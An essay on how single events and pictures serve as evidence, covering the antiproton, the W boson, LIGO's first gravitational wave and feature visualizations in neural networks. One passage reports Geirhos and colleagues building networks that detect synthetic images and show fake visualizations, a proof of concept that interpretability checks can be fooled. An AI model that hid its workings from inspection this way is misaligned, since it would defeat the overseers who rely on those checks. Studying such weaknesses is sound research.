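Since all the particles had nearly the same momentum, the group could tell them apart by speed alone. At this momentum, a pion, which is much lighter than a proton, travels at 0.99 times the speed of light, while an antiproton travels at 0.78 times. The pion takes about 40 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to cover the 40 feet between the first two counters, and the antiproton takes about 51.

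Even at the highest energy, the channel carried 44,000 pions for every antiproton, so the group measured speed in two ways, by time of flight and with two Cherenkov counters. A charged particle gives off a flash of Cherenkov light when it moves through a transparent material faster than light does in that material. One counter responded to everything above a certain speed, and the other only to a narrow range of speeds.

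| Counter | Responds to | Required for an antiproton |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Any charged particle | A pulse |
| S2, 40 feet farther on | Any charged particle | A pulse about 51 nanoseconds after S1 |
| C1 | Charged particles faster than 0.79*c* | No pulse |
| C2 | Charged particles between 0.75*c* and 0.78*c* | A pulse |
| S3, behind C2 | Any charged particle | A pulse |

A single pion reaches S2 too early to be mistaken for an antiproton. But if one pion goes through S1 and another goes through S2 about 51 nanoseconds later, the two pulses look like those of a single slow particle. C2 should not respond to pions, but about 3% set it off by scattering inside it. With 44,000 pions for each antiproton, that is about 1,300 false signals per antiproton, so C2 alone could not pick out the antiprotons. The group dealt with both problems by using C1 as a veto. They rejected any event with a pulse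 from C1, because the pulse meant that something too fast to be an antiproton had gone through.

They applied this veto after recording the pulses. When S1, S2, C2 and S3 all fired at the right times, an oscilloscope drew the pulses from S1, S2 and C1 as a trace, and a camera photographed it. About two-thirds of the traces in the antiproton runs were accidental coincidences. According to Steiner, Wiegand, the group's electronics expert, insisted on photographing the pulses, and the junior members had to develop and scan hundreds of feet of film. So this counter experiment also involved scanning film, although the film showed pulses instead of tracks.

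### Changing the settings

The flight times of the remaining events gave the first sign that they were not accidental coincidences. The circuit accepted anything within 6 nanoseconds of the expected time, but the antiproton candidates clustered within 1 or 2 nanoseconds of it, while the accidental coincidences were spread more widely. If accidents fell evenly across the window, about a third would land within 2 nanoseconds of the centre, so a whole group of events there is much harder to explain as accidents than a single event, which would prove little.

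Chamberlain and colleagues then changed the apparatus in several ways to see whether the counts changed as they should if the particles were antiprotons.

- They changed the strength of the magnets but left the speed selection alone. At a fixed speed, momentum is proportional to mass, so magnets set for 10% more momentum select particles with 10% more mass. The counts peaked at the proton's mass, and the group saw no background at settings well above or below it.
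- They moved the target and reversed the magnets so that ordinary protons came down the channel. The apparatus detected them, and the peak for antiprotons matched the one for protons.
- They lowered the energy of the Bevatron. Antiprotons became rarer compared with pions, and at the lowest of three energies the group found none, as expected if making one takes a minimum energy.

The group considered the test at different mass settings one of its most important, because background should appear at any setting. Accidental coincidences between pions depend on the number of pions and the timing window, so they should not peak at the proton mass. The energy test was weaker because it had only three points and the angle at which the particles left the target also changed with the energy, from 3 to 8 degrees.

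The group also considered known particles that might be mistaken for antiprotons. A negative hydrogen ion, a proton with two electrons, has nearly the right mass and charge, but it would almost certainly have lost its electrons in the counters. The known unstable particles had the wrong masses, and too many would have decayed during the flight, which took about a ten-millionth of a second. The group could not exclude an unknown negative particle with a mass very close to the proton's.

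More counting would not have removed this last doubt. By the end of November, *Antiprotons* (Chamberlain, Segrè and Wiegand, 1955) could report about 250 particles with an average mass of 1,840 ± 90 electron masses, but it still described the identification as "not absolutely established". A larger sample makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't help distinguish two kinds of particle that would set off the same counters in the same order.

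### What the emulsions added

When an antiproton meets a proton or neutron, both particles should disappear and release their combined rest energy, 2*mc*², or 1,876 MeV. Other negative particles of the same mass would not do this. The counters measured the particles in flight but did not record what happened to them afterward. Nuclear emulsions could record both the arriving particle and what came out when it stopped.

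In February 1955, physicists in Rome led by Edoardo Amaldi found two "stars" in an emulsion that cosmic rays had struck two years earlier. A star is a burst of tracks from a point where a nucleus has broken up. One track seemed to lead from the first star to the second, as if an antiproton had emerged from one and annihilated in the other. Battimelli (2025), in *The Discovery of the Antiproton between Rome and Berkeley*, describes the group's caution about this event, which they nicknamed Faustina. They estimated how many such alignments chance would produce in the volume they had searched, much as a counter physicist estimates accidental coincidences. The number was small enough that they looked for a physical explanation, but they removed the words "heavy particle" from the paper's title and wrote that only similar events could give a final answer.

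Amaldi then wrote to Segrè and proposed looking for such events in emulsions exposed at the Bevatron. Gerson Goldhaber, who led the emulsion work in Segrè's group and whose brother had made the bet, exposed the first plates in August 1955. The group had put five inches of copper in front of the emulsion to slow the antiprotons, a design that Goldhaber (2005) calls a mistake in *The Observation of Antiproton Annihilation*. The copper absorbed many of the antiprotons and added a confusing background of protons. Months of scanning in Berkeley and Rome produced one event, with a visible energy of 826 MeV. That is less than the 938 MeV rest energy of a particle with the mass of a proton, so the incoming particle's own rest energy could account for it. The event was consistent with annihilation but did not prove it.

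For the next attempt, the group used slower particles, removed the copper and added a magnet to sweep away protons. About 500,000 pions still accompanied each antiproton, but antiprotons now left tracks about twice as dense as those of pions. Gösta Ekspong followed one of the first such tracks for 12 centimetres to where the particle stopped and produced a star with eight tracks. Chamberlain, Chupp and colleagues added up the energy of those tracks and got 1,300 ± 50 MeV (*Example of an Antiproton-Nucleon Annihilation*, 1956). That is more than the arriving particle's own disappearance could have supplied, so a proton or neutron in the emulsion must have disappeared too.

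The group was unsure which particles had made some of the tracks, so it repeated the calculation with the assignments that gave the least energy. Including the unseen neutral particles needed to balance the momentum, the total was still at least 1,134 ± 55 MeV, about three standard deviations above the limit. Chamberlain, Chupp and colleagues called the event conclusive proof. Like the omega-minus photograph, it was convincing because of several measurements of one event, though the error bars made the argument partly statistical. The five groups that studied emulsions from this beam eventually found 35 antiprotons, and in more than half of their stars the visible energy exceeded the antiproton's rest energy.

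Historians and participants disagree about how much the discovery owed to these pictures. Galison presents the discovery as a success for counters, since the original claim rested on their statistics and clear images came only later. Orrman-Rossiter (2021), in *Observation and Annihilation*, argues that physicists accepted the counter result as proof of discovery only once they also had the images of annihilation. Goldhaber thinks the counters established necessary conditions for an antiproton and the emulsions supplied the sufficient one. He led the emulsion work, but Chamberlain, who had worked on the counters, also credited Ekspong's star with "the final visual proof" in his Nobel lecture. The reservations in the group's 1955 papers support Goldhaber's division of the credit. The counters had shown that a long-lived negative particle with the mass of a proton existed, and the star showed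 that it annihilated as an antiproton should.

### Control and its price

The best argument for the counters was the control they gave over the experiment. The Rome group could not reverse a magnet or lower the beam energy to see whether Faustina went away. The Berkeley group could do both, and each change could have proved its explanation wrong. It could also correct mistakes while the experiment was running. Steiner recalls that the group had some magnets slightly mistuned at first and quickly fixed them. It saw its first candidate on 22 September, using beam time given up by another Berkeley group. The first event in the emulsions exposed in August was found about three months after exposure.

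Part of this advantage came from the accelerator, which image physicists could use too. Ekspong knew which tracks to follow because his star came from a beam of known momentum and direction. But an accelerator alone was not enough, since two other Berkeley groups had looked for annihilations in the summer of 1955, one with emulsions and the other with a cloud chamber, and found nothing.

Image physicists could object that the counters had been set up to find what theory predicted. The apparatus recorded a particle only if it had the chosen charge, momentum and speed and lived long enough to reach the end. If the target had also been producing an unknown negative particle 20% heavier than a proton, that particle would have travelled at about 0.73 times the speed of light at 1.19 GeV/*c*. This was too slow for C2, so the camera would not have recorded it. The group would have noticed the particle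 only if it had set the magnets for that mass. Anderson could find a positron without looking for one because his chamber did not select particles in this way.

Oddly Influenced describes a related worry among image physicists, that the antiproton result depended on a chain of assumptions, any of which might be wrong without anyone noticing. The tests with different settings answered much of this worry, because a mistake in the timing or the veto would have had to produce a false peak at exactly the proton's mass. The tests could not recover what the apparatus had not recorded, most importantly what finally happened to the antiproton. The group knew this information was missing and was already looking for it with emulsions. The trigger that would have discarded neutral-current events was more dangerous, because the experimenters later needed those events.

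The emulsion physicists also selected which tracks to follow. With half a million pions for every antiproton, they followed only tracks about twice as dense as a pion's and within 5 degrees of the beam. But the emulsion had already recorded the other tracks, so they could go back to the same plates and look for something else. The counter physicists could go back to the two-thirds of traces they had rejected as accidents, but particles that never triggered the oscilloscope left no trace on the film.

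## Single events from electronic detectors: the W boson of 1983 and the gravitational wave of 2015

The Berkeley group used counters to select antiprotons and used emulsions to see what happened to them. In the 1970s, physicists began to build electronic detectors that could both select a collision and record it in enough detail to make a picture. With these detectors, physicists in the logic tradition could look for golden events too.

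### Pictures drawn by computers

Physicists had long wanted such an instrument. According to Galison, Glaser hoped in 1952 to build a bubble chamber that would photograph only interesting cosmic-ray events, but twenty years later nobody had built one. In the mid-1960s, Soviet physicists built streamer chambers, modified spark chambers that showed a trail of light along a particle's path, but these never became important. The third attempt, which used wire chambers and computers, succeeded.

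They also needed larger detectors, because new accelerators collided two beams head-on and the particles flew out in all directions. The Mark I detector at Stanford, which ran from 1973 to 1976, surrounded the collision point with cylinders of wire spark chambers inside a magnet. A computer joined the points where a particle had crossed the cylinders into a track, and physicists found the particle's momentum from the track's curvature, as they would with a photograph. Galison (1997), in *Pure and Hybrid Detectors*, uses Mark I to show how the image and logic traditions came together. Its users also relied on counting. They discovered the psi particle in 1974 because the collision rate rose more than a hundredfold when they raised the beam energy by only 2.5 MeV.

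The time projection chamber is a volume of gas in an electric field, which pulls the electrons freed by a passing particle toward one end. Their arrival position gives two coordinates for each point on the particle's track, and their travel time gives the third. David Gooding, who reviewed Galison's book in the same symposium as Hughes, notes that the chamber could produce three-dimensional images of large numbers of events. It therefore combined the detail of a photograph with the quantity of data that counter physicists were used to.

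American laboratories were closing their bubble-chamber groups around this time, and many members joined electronic experiments. Galison thinks the design of many of these experiments makes sense only as a collaboration between former bubble-chamber physicists, who wanted clear visual evidence, and wire-chamber physicists, who wanted data they could select electronically. Perl, for example, searched for individually persuasive tau leptons on Mark I. Cline, who had wanted to see golden events before he accepted neutral currents, worked with Carlo Rubbia and Peter McIntyre to propose a new kind of collider in 1976. Rubbia had worked almost entirely with electronic detectors.

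An electronic picture depends on more choices than a photograph does. The trigger selects which collisions to keep, and software groups points into tracks. By the 1990s, as Masters wrote in Times Higher Education, no one person could understand the whole apparatus. A physicist who accepts one of these pictures therefore has to trust other people's work on the trigger and the software.

### Six events from a billion collisions

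The collider that Rubbia, Cline and McIntyre proposed was meant to produce the W boson, a particle that carries the weak interaction. Theory predicted a mass of about 82 GeV, nearly 90 times that of a proton and too heavy for any existing accelerator to produce. CERN converted its largest proton accelerator to collide protons with antiprotons. Di Lella and Rubbia estimate in *The Discovery of the W and Z Particles* (2015) that this required about 30 billion antiprotons a day, whereas the Berkeley group had announced the discovery of the antiproton based on sixty of them.

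A W boson decays too quickly to leave a track. About 70% of the time it decays into a quark and an antiquark, which appear as two narrow sprays of particles called jets. Ordinary collisions produce so many pairs of jets that physicists could not pick out the ones from a W. They looked instead for its rarer decay into an electron and a neutrino.

The electron from such a decay should have a large momentum at right angles to the beam and no other particles close to it. The neutrino escapes, but the momenta at right angles to the beam must add up to zero, so physicists can infer its presence when the momenta of the visible particles don't. To measure this imbalance, the physicists of UA1, one of two experiments at the collider, surrounded the collision point with calorimeters, which absorb particles and measure their energy. A wire chamber inside the calorimeters gave what Arnison, Astbury and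 colleagues (1983), in *Experimental Observation of Isolated Large Transverse Energy Electrons with Associated Missing Energy*, called "a bubble-chamber quality picture" of each collision.

UA1 collected its data over 30 days in November and December 1982. At the predicted production rate, 7 to 11 of the roughly one billion collisions should have produced a W that decayed into an electron and a neutrino, before allowing for losses in detection. The group searched for them as follows, where "transverse" means measured at right angles to the beam.

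| Requirement | Events left |
|---|---|
| All collisions | about 1,000,000,000 |
| Any of four triggers fires | 975,000 |
| The electron trigger fires (at least 10 GeV of transverse energy in a small area) | 140,000 |
| More than 15 GeV in that area | 28,000 |
| A good track with transverse momentum above 7 GeV/*c* | 2,125 |
| The track leads to a pair of calorimeter modules with more than 15 GeV | 1,106 |
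| Few other particles enter the same modules | 276 |
| The position of the energy matches the track | 167 |
| Almost no energy gets through to the outer calorimeter | 72 |
| The energy matches the momentum of the track | 39 |
| No jets | 5 |

Electrons stop in the inner calorimeter, while pions usually reach the outer one, so the energy measured there helps tell them apart. Physicists examined each of the 39 remaining events on a graphics terminal, much as Samios had done with film on a scanning table. They found jets or electron-positron pairs in 34 of them, which left five with neither. A similar search at the ends of the detector produced a sixth event without jets.

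The group had not yet used missing energy to select events. When it checked, the events with jets had essentially none, while the five events without jets from the central part of the detector had missing transverse energy of 24 to 41 GeV, with uncertainties of 2 to 5 GeV. It pointed within about 7 degrees of the direction opposite the electron. This was to be expected, because an energetic electron with no jet to balance it must usually have something unseen on the other side. The finding that needed explaining was the existence of isolated, energetic electrons with nothing visible to balance them.

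In a second search of the same 2,125 events, the group selected those with large missing energy, without requiring the track to look like an electron's. This left seven events without jets, including the five from the first search. The other two could have come from a W decaying into a tau lepton. Both searches required an isolated track and excluded jets, so they were not independent, but they found the same five events through different measurements.

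Arnison and colleagues then considered what else could have produced the electrons. A pion can look like an electron, but only about three in a thousand pions of 40 GeV leave as little energy in the outer calorimeter as an electron does. The group looked for recognizable isolated, energetic pions and found none, so ones that look like electrons should be even rarer. An electron-positron pair from a photon could also pass for a single electron if one of the two escaped detection. By the group's formula, this should have happened about 0.04 times in the whole sample. The group also judged that pairs of heavy quarks would very rarely imitate the signal.

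One of the events had an electron with a transverse momentum of 38 GeV/*c* and missing transverse energy of 40 GeV almost exactly opposite. If *p*ₑ and *p*ᵥ are the transverse momenta of the electron and neutrino and *φ* is the angle between them, the quantity

*m*ₜ = √(2*p*ₑ*p*ᵥ(1 − cos *φ*))

can't be larger than the mass of the particle that decayed, apart from measurement errors. Here it is √(2 × 38 × 40 × 2), or about 78 GeV. The group's fit to its events gave a mass of 81 ± 5 GeV, in good agreement with the prediction.

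### Whether one event was enough

Arnison and colleagues based their case for the W boson on both the number of events and their appearance, which agreed with the theory. Their paper describes six events and prints computer pictures of two. They left the sixth event out of their final analysis because a nearby track suggested that the electron might belong to an electron-positron pair. Galison cites this paper when he writes that the 1983 announcement of the W and the related Z boson was the first time physicists had presented a single electronic event to their colleagues as sufficient proof that a particle existed, but the paper doesn't make that argument.

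The announcement of the Z also rested on more than one event. By Di Lella and Rubbia's account, UA1 found four events in 1983 with two clear electrons and one with two muons. Galison also says that it became routine to extract a handful of golden events from a background billions of times larger, which describes the 1983 results better than his stronger claim does. The stronger claim may be true of how physicists showed the pictures in lectures, but one can't tell from the paper.

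A rough calculation shows how much the additional events helped. If hidden electron-positron pairs were the only background, with an average of 0.04 events, the chance of seeing at least one would be about 4%, and the chance of seeing five or more would be about one in a billion. The missing energy makes even a single event stronger evidence than the 4% suggests. However, the calculation covers only one source of error and assumes that the group estimated it correctly. More events from the same detector would not correct a mistake that affected all of them.

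A second detector, UA2, gave some protection against such a mistake. UA1 presented its events at CERN on 20 January 1983, and UA2 presented four of its own the next day. By the end of 1985, UA1 had recorded 290 decays of the W into an electron and a neutrino, and UA2 had recorded 251.

### A single signal in two detectors

In February 2016, physicists announced the first direct detection of a gravitational wave, a discovery that depended on one event. A gravitational wave is a travelling distortion of space that slightly stretches distances in one direction while shrinking them in another. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) searches for these waves with two detectors, one in Hanford, Washington, and the other in Livingston, Louisiana. Each detector uses laser light to compare the lengths of two four-kilometre arms set at right angles.

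On 14 September 2015, both detectors recorded a signal lasting about a fifth of a second. Physicists call it GW150914, after the date. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott, 2016) gives a peak strain, or fractional change in length, of 10⁻²¹. Over four kilometres, this is a change of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

The signal reached Livingston about 7 milliseconds before Hanford. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light and needs at most 10 milliseconds to get from one site to the other, so the delay was consistent with a wave. But both detectors produce brief bursts of noise, and a burst in one could occur close to a burst in the other by chance. Physicists can't shield a detector from gravitational waves to measure the noise alone, and the noise is too irregular to predict from a formula.

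### Measuring the background by shifting time

The LIGO group solved this problem with a more elaborate version of the counter physicists' method of counting pulses too far apart in time to share a cause. Abbott, Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *GW150914*, describe the procedure for 16 days of data:

1. A computer compared each detector's data with about 250,000 calculated signals, called templates, from pairs of merging black holes or neutron stars. It recorded every good match and gave it a score, which it lowered if the shape of the signal was wrong.
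2. The computer kept pairs of matches, one from each detector, that involved the same template and came within 15 milliseconds of each other. This allows 10 milliseconds for travel and 5 for timing errors. It combined the two scores by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For GW150914 the scores were 19.5 and 13.3, which gives 23.6.
3. The group then shifted all the times from one detector by 0.1 seconds and searched for pairs again. No gravitational wave could arrive at the two sites that far apart, so any pair found this way was accidental.
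4. The group repeated this with shifts of 0.2 seconds, 0.3 seconds and so on, about ten million times, and recorded the score of every accidental pair.
5. Finally, it counted how many accidental pairs scored at least as high as the real candidate.

Each shift provides up to 16 days of background. *The PyCBC search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescence* (2015) gives the total background as *T*²/*δ* for data of length *T* and a step of *δ*. With 16 days of data and a step of 0.1 seconds, the total is about 600,000 years. The group's figure was 608,000 years.

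None of the accidental pairs scored as high as GW150914, so the group could only set an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. It had divided the templates into three classes and allowed for a false alarm in any of them, so the limit was three in 608,000 years, or one in 203,000 years. If *n* accidental pairs score above a candidate in a background time *T*_b, the probability of at least one such false alarm during the observation time *T* is

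*F* = 1 − exp(−*T*(1 + *n*)/*T*_b).

With *n* = 0, this gives 7 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying by three for the classes gives 2 × 10⁻⁷, or 5.1 standard deviations.

The group had chosen its settings using earlier data and froze them when the signal appeared, so it could not adjust the search to make the event look more significant. The same search found a weaker candidate on 12 October 2015, with a false-alarm rate of one in 2.3 years. Noise had about a 2% chance of producing a candidate that strong in 16 days, and the group did not claim it as a detection. Both were single events, and the measured background gave the group a reason to accept only the first.

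### What the false-alarm rate depends on

The 608,000 years of background come from rearranging the same 16 days of data, so they can't include a kind of noise that didn't occur in those days. More data helps with this. *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) covers about three times as much data and still reports no background event as strong as GW150914. Because the background time grows with the square of the observation time, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate fell to 6 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or about one in 1.7 million years.

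The method also requires the noise in the two detectors to be unrelated. If something disturbed both sites at once, shifting the times would misalign its traces in the two detectors, and the estimate would miss it. The group therefore checked the seismometers, magnetometers, microphones and other sensors at each site. Abbott reports that environmental disturbances could account for at most 6% of the signal's strength.

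The false-alarm rate also depends on which noise events the signal is compared with. A second search looked for any brief signal that appeared in both detectors, without using templates. *Observing gravitational-wave transient GW150914 with minimal assumptions* (2016) describes how this search sorted events by shape and measured each against the background of its own class, using 67,400 years of shifted data. When GW150914 was compared only with events that also rose in frequency, the false-alarm rate was below one in 22,500 years. When the group also included events of other shapes, apart from known types of noise, the rate was one in 8,400 years, and the signal was still significant.

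A low false-alarm rate makes accidental noise an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't identify the source. To do that, physicists had to examine the signal in detail, as Anderson had examined his track. Its frequency rose from 35 to 150 cycles a second over about eight cycles, as it would if two orbiting objects were spiralling together. From the rate of increase, the group calculated a total mass of at least about 70 suns. At the signal's peak, the objects were orbiting 75 times a second, which would put them about 350 kilometres apart. Two black holes were the only known objects heavy and compact enough. Two neutron stars would be too light, and a neutron star and a black hole that fitted the other measurements would have merged at a much lower frequency.

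## Feature visualizations: pictures of what a unit responds to

A feature visualization is an image that a computer generates to activate one unit in a neural network as strongly as possible. It doesn't record an event, as a cloud-chamber photograph does. These images are often striking, and researchers have based many of their ideas about image networks on them. But to use one as evidence, they have to show that the unit responds to the same thing in ordinary photographs.

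### From noise to a picture

Most of this research concerns networks that classify photographs, above all InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which learned from a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. The network applies the same detectors at every position in an image. Researchers usually treat one detector as a unit and average its activation over all positions. They make a picture for a unit as follows:

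1. They start with an image of random noise and compute the unit's activation, *a*.
2. They compute the gradient of *a*, which gives, for each pixel value, how much a small increase would raise or lower the activation.
3. They change all the pixel values slightly in the direction that raises it. The image *x* becomes *x* + *η*∇*a*(*x*), where *η* is a small number.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

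The AI Frontiers article dates this method to 2015, but *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan and colleagues.

An image made this way tends to look like noise, even though it activates the unit strongly. Researchers therefore add a regularizer, a penalty *R*(*x*) on images that don't look like photographs, and maximize *a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*), where *λ* sets the penalty's weight.

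To see how the penalty shapes the picture, suppose a unit responds equally strongly, with weight *w*, to a broad band of light and to a fine texture. A pattern with strength *s* in the image raises the activation by *ws*. Let the penalty for the pattern be *s*²(1 + *k*²)/2, where *k* measures how fine it is. The activation minus the penalty is then largest at *s* = *w*/(1 + *k*²). A broad band with *k* close to 0 appears at close to its full strength, *w*, while a texture with *k* = 3 appears at *w*/10. A viewer would probably conclude that the unit detects broad bands and miss its equal response to the texture. Real regularizers are more complicated, but they also make the image look more natural than it would if it depended only on the unit.

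### A floppy-ear detector

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article about GoogLeNet, includes units whose visualizations look like the drooping ears of dogs. The article adds two kinds of evidence from a photograph of a Labrador retriever. A heat map over the photograph shows where a unit is active, and an attribution score estimates how much the unit contributed to the network's answer. The attribution is the unit's activation multiplied by the rate at which the answer's score rises with that activation. If the activation is 4 and raising it by 1 adds 0.5 to the score for "Labrador retriever", the attribution is 2.

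The article also reports that GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how long and droopy the ears are and in what surrounds them. The label "floppy ear" would omit these differences, which is one reason the article gives for preferring pictures to verbal labels.

This evidence resembles the omega-minus photograph in that several measurements of one case have to agree. A heat map that was brightest over the grass would have counted against the floppy-ear interpretation. But the Brookhaven group could compare its results with known particle masses, and there is no such known value for an ear detector. The attribution score also assumes that the answer changes linearly with the activation, and the article acknowledges that no attribution method is clearly the right one. A more direct test would be to set the unit's activation to zero, run the photograph again and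 see how far the Labrador score falls.

It is also hard to generalize from GoogLeNet. The article used this network because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, and at the time its authors didn't know why.

### Testing the pictures on people

The usual argument for using synthetic images, rather than the photographs that activate a unit most, is that things occur together in photographs. Dogs' eyes appear with dogs' faces, so photographs of dogs may not show which of the two a unit responds to. An optimized image should contain only what activates the unit.

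Borowski and colleagues tested whether the images give people this information. They showed participants nine images that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least. Participants then chose which of two new photographs they thought would activate the unit strongly. The reference images were synthetic in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others. Synthetic images helped a good deal, but photographs helped more. Participants who saw photographs also answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster on average.

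The comparison arguably favored photographs unfairly, because participants also had to judge photographs. The group replied that these explanations are meant to show how units behave on natural images. That seems right, since few people need to know how a unit behaves on images that only an optimizer would produce. But the new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range, which made the task as easy as possible, so the accuracies are closer to an upper limit than to what a researcher could expect in ordinary use.

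The experiment also addressed the suspicion that researchers publish only unusually clear visualizations. Participants did slightly better with units that researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret than with random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment had too few participants to rule out a modest difference.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested more directly whether synthetic images isolate the cause of a unit's response. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The study had 323 online participants and more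 than 12,000 trials.

| Experiment | No reference images | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 participants | close to 50% | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Borowski and colleagues, 23 participants | not tested | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered patches | 60 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | about 66–67% |

Guessing would give 50% in each experiment, but in the patch experiment participants got 60% right with no reference images. Some may have assumed that the unit responded to the main object in the photograph. This 60% corresponds to the background in a counting experiment, so synthetic images added about 8 percentage points, not the 18 measured from chance. Going by the study's error bars, which cover two standard errors on each side, the gain is about three standard errors, and the difference between synthetic images and photographs is less than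 one. Synthetic images therefore gave people some information about what caused the activation, but there was no sign in the experiment that they isolated the cause better than photographs did.

### Pictures from outside the normal range

Optimization usually pushes a unit's activation far higher than any photograph does. The picture may therefore show how the unit behaves at activations it never reaches in normal use. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) used this difference to build networks whose visualizations had nothing to do with their normal behavior.

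In InceptionV1, they took a unit that responds to feathers and added a small circuit containing a classifier that told photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit passes on the feather unit's signal for photographs and the signal of a unit that responds to doughnuts for synthetic images. Someone visualizing the new unit would see a doughnut, although with photographs the unit responds only to feathers. When the group used such circuits to swap the visualizations of all the units in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

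They could also manipulate the visualizations without a classifier. Suppose that photographs never push a unit's activation above 10 but optimization can push it to 50. An added component could stay at zero until the activation passes 10 and then grow quickly. The component does nothing when the network processes photographs, but it can determine what the visualization looks like. The group used this technique on another image network, ResNet-50, to give all 512 units in a layer nearly identical pictures without changing the network's accuracy.

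Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit designed to deceive, and Geirhos and colleagues offered these networks mainly as a proof of concept. They then tested visualizations from unmodified networks. If a visualization for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat. They measured how similarly each layer processes two photographs of the same class and treated this as the upper limit for a good visualization. The visualizations fell well below that limit because the networks processed them largely along different paths from the photographs.

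The group concluded from this that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. The experiments with people suggest a weaker conclusion. Participants who saw synthetic images chose the right photograph 82% of the time in one experiment and 72% in another, so the images must have something in common with what the units respond to in photographs. The group's proof is a stronger objection. It shows that a visualization can be guaranteed reliable only if the researcher already knows a lot about the network, and a researcher who knew that much would need the picture less.

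### Top examples and the choice of dataset

Researchers can use real inputs instead of synthetic images. They sort the inputs by how strongly each one activates the unit, then look for what the top ones have in common. These top-activating examples are especially common in research on language models, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts.

The examples that most activate a unit depend on the dataset, so they can be misleading. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, describes a case in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences in one dataset that most activated neuron 221 strongly suggested that it encoded song titles, but the pattern did not hold in other datasets. The group found that this kind of illusion was common in BERT and advised researchers to use several datasets.

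A direction in a network's activations may match a concept within one dataset without matching it in general. For example, a neuron might respond to short phrases with many capital letters. Its top examples would be song titles in a dataset about music, and might be case names in a dataset of legal documents. A researcher who had only the music dataset could collect a hundred examples and still wrongly conclude that the neuron responds to song titles. Testing the neuron on a second dataset is the same kind of check as producing positrons with radioactive sources, which laboratories did in 1933.

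Top examples also leave out most of what a neuron does, since the top 20 sentences out of 100,000 are 0.02% of the data. Borowski and colleagues mention the same criticism of visualizations. A feature that produces 70% of the maximum activation may never appear in the picture, even if it is much more common in real inputs.

### Intuition and hypotheses

Ari Morcos and Matthew Leavitt argued in a 2020 workshop paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, that such methods had misled the field. They said researchers too often assumed that their methods represented the network faithfully and that a few examples represented the phenomenon. A good graphic makes people feel they understand something whether or not it is accurate, so they recommended being more sceptical of pictures that feel more intuitive.

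They borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár in which the strongest response is a bad guide to the typical one. In the example, a unit detects random noise, like the static on an old television, and its activation is higher the more probable an image is as noise. The most probable image has every pixel at its average value, so the visualization would be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like real static. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each contains 150,528 numbers. If each number varies independently, a typical sample of noise lies about √150,528, or 388, standard deviations from the grey square, and almost no sample would come close to it.

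Morcos and Leavitt also questioned whether units with a clear meaning matter much to the network. In image networks, Morcos and colleagues had found that switching off units that responded selectively to one class of object did no more damage than switching off units that were hard to interpret. Leavitt and Morcos later trained networks with a penalty on selectivity and found that they could do as well or better without it. When other researchers removed a neuron that seemed to detect whether a text was positive or negative, the network could still tell the difference nearly as well. However, one study of language tasks found that switching off neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than switching off less selective ones.

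The usual defence of feature visualizations is that they suggest hypotheses for later tests. Morcos and Leavitt accept this use and show what a good test might look like. If a network needs its curve detectors, switching them off should reduce its accuracy on round objects, and the most selective detectors should make the most difference. In 1947, Rochester and Butler's two forked tracks similarly gave the Manchester group a reason to look for more. A picture used this way only has to be worth following up. The defence fails if nobody follows up, and the follow-up to one of the best-known findings about InceptionV1 took years.

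### The neuron studies of 2026

InceptionV1 contains a unit that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, meaning that it appears to respond to several unrelated things. Many explained this by superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more concepts than units stores unrelated concepts in the same units. In 2019, Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog units, and published it as an example of superposition.

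In October 2026, Cammarata called this a misreading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. If the network had been storing the car in the combination of dog units, a later part of the network should have used that combination to recover the car, but none did. Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit the two researchers showed and the only one Cammarata ever saw, and that to Cammarata's knowledge nobody has published another. Logic physicists had warned that anything can happen once, and by Cammarata's account the researchers had also misinterpreted the single case they had.

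Cammarata now thinks the unit that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The same examples can support either interpretation. If the V-shape explanation is right, the unit should also activate on a V that belongs to neither a cat nor a car, which a researcher can test by drawing one.

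The evidence for superposition isn't limited to one circuit, since researchers had also reported that neurons in language models activate on many unrelated inputs. Cammarata's argument about language models therefore relies on counts. Each neuron has two "poles", its positive and its negative activations. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and definitions, so one can't read them as progress on a single scale. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation one counts and what one regards as "one thing".

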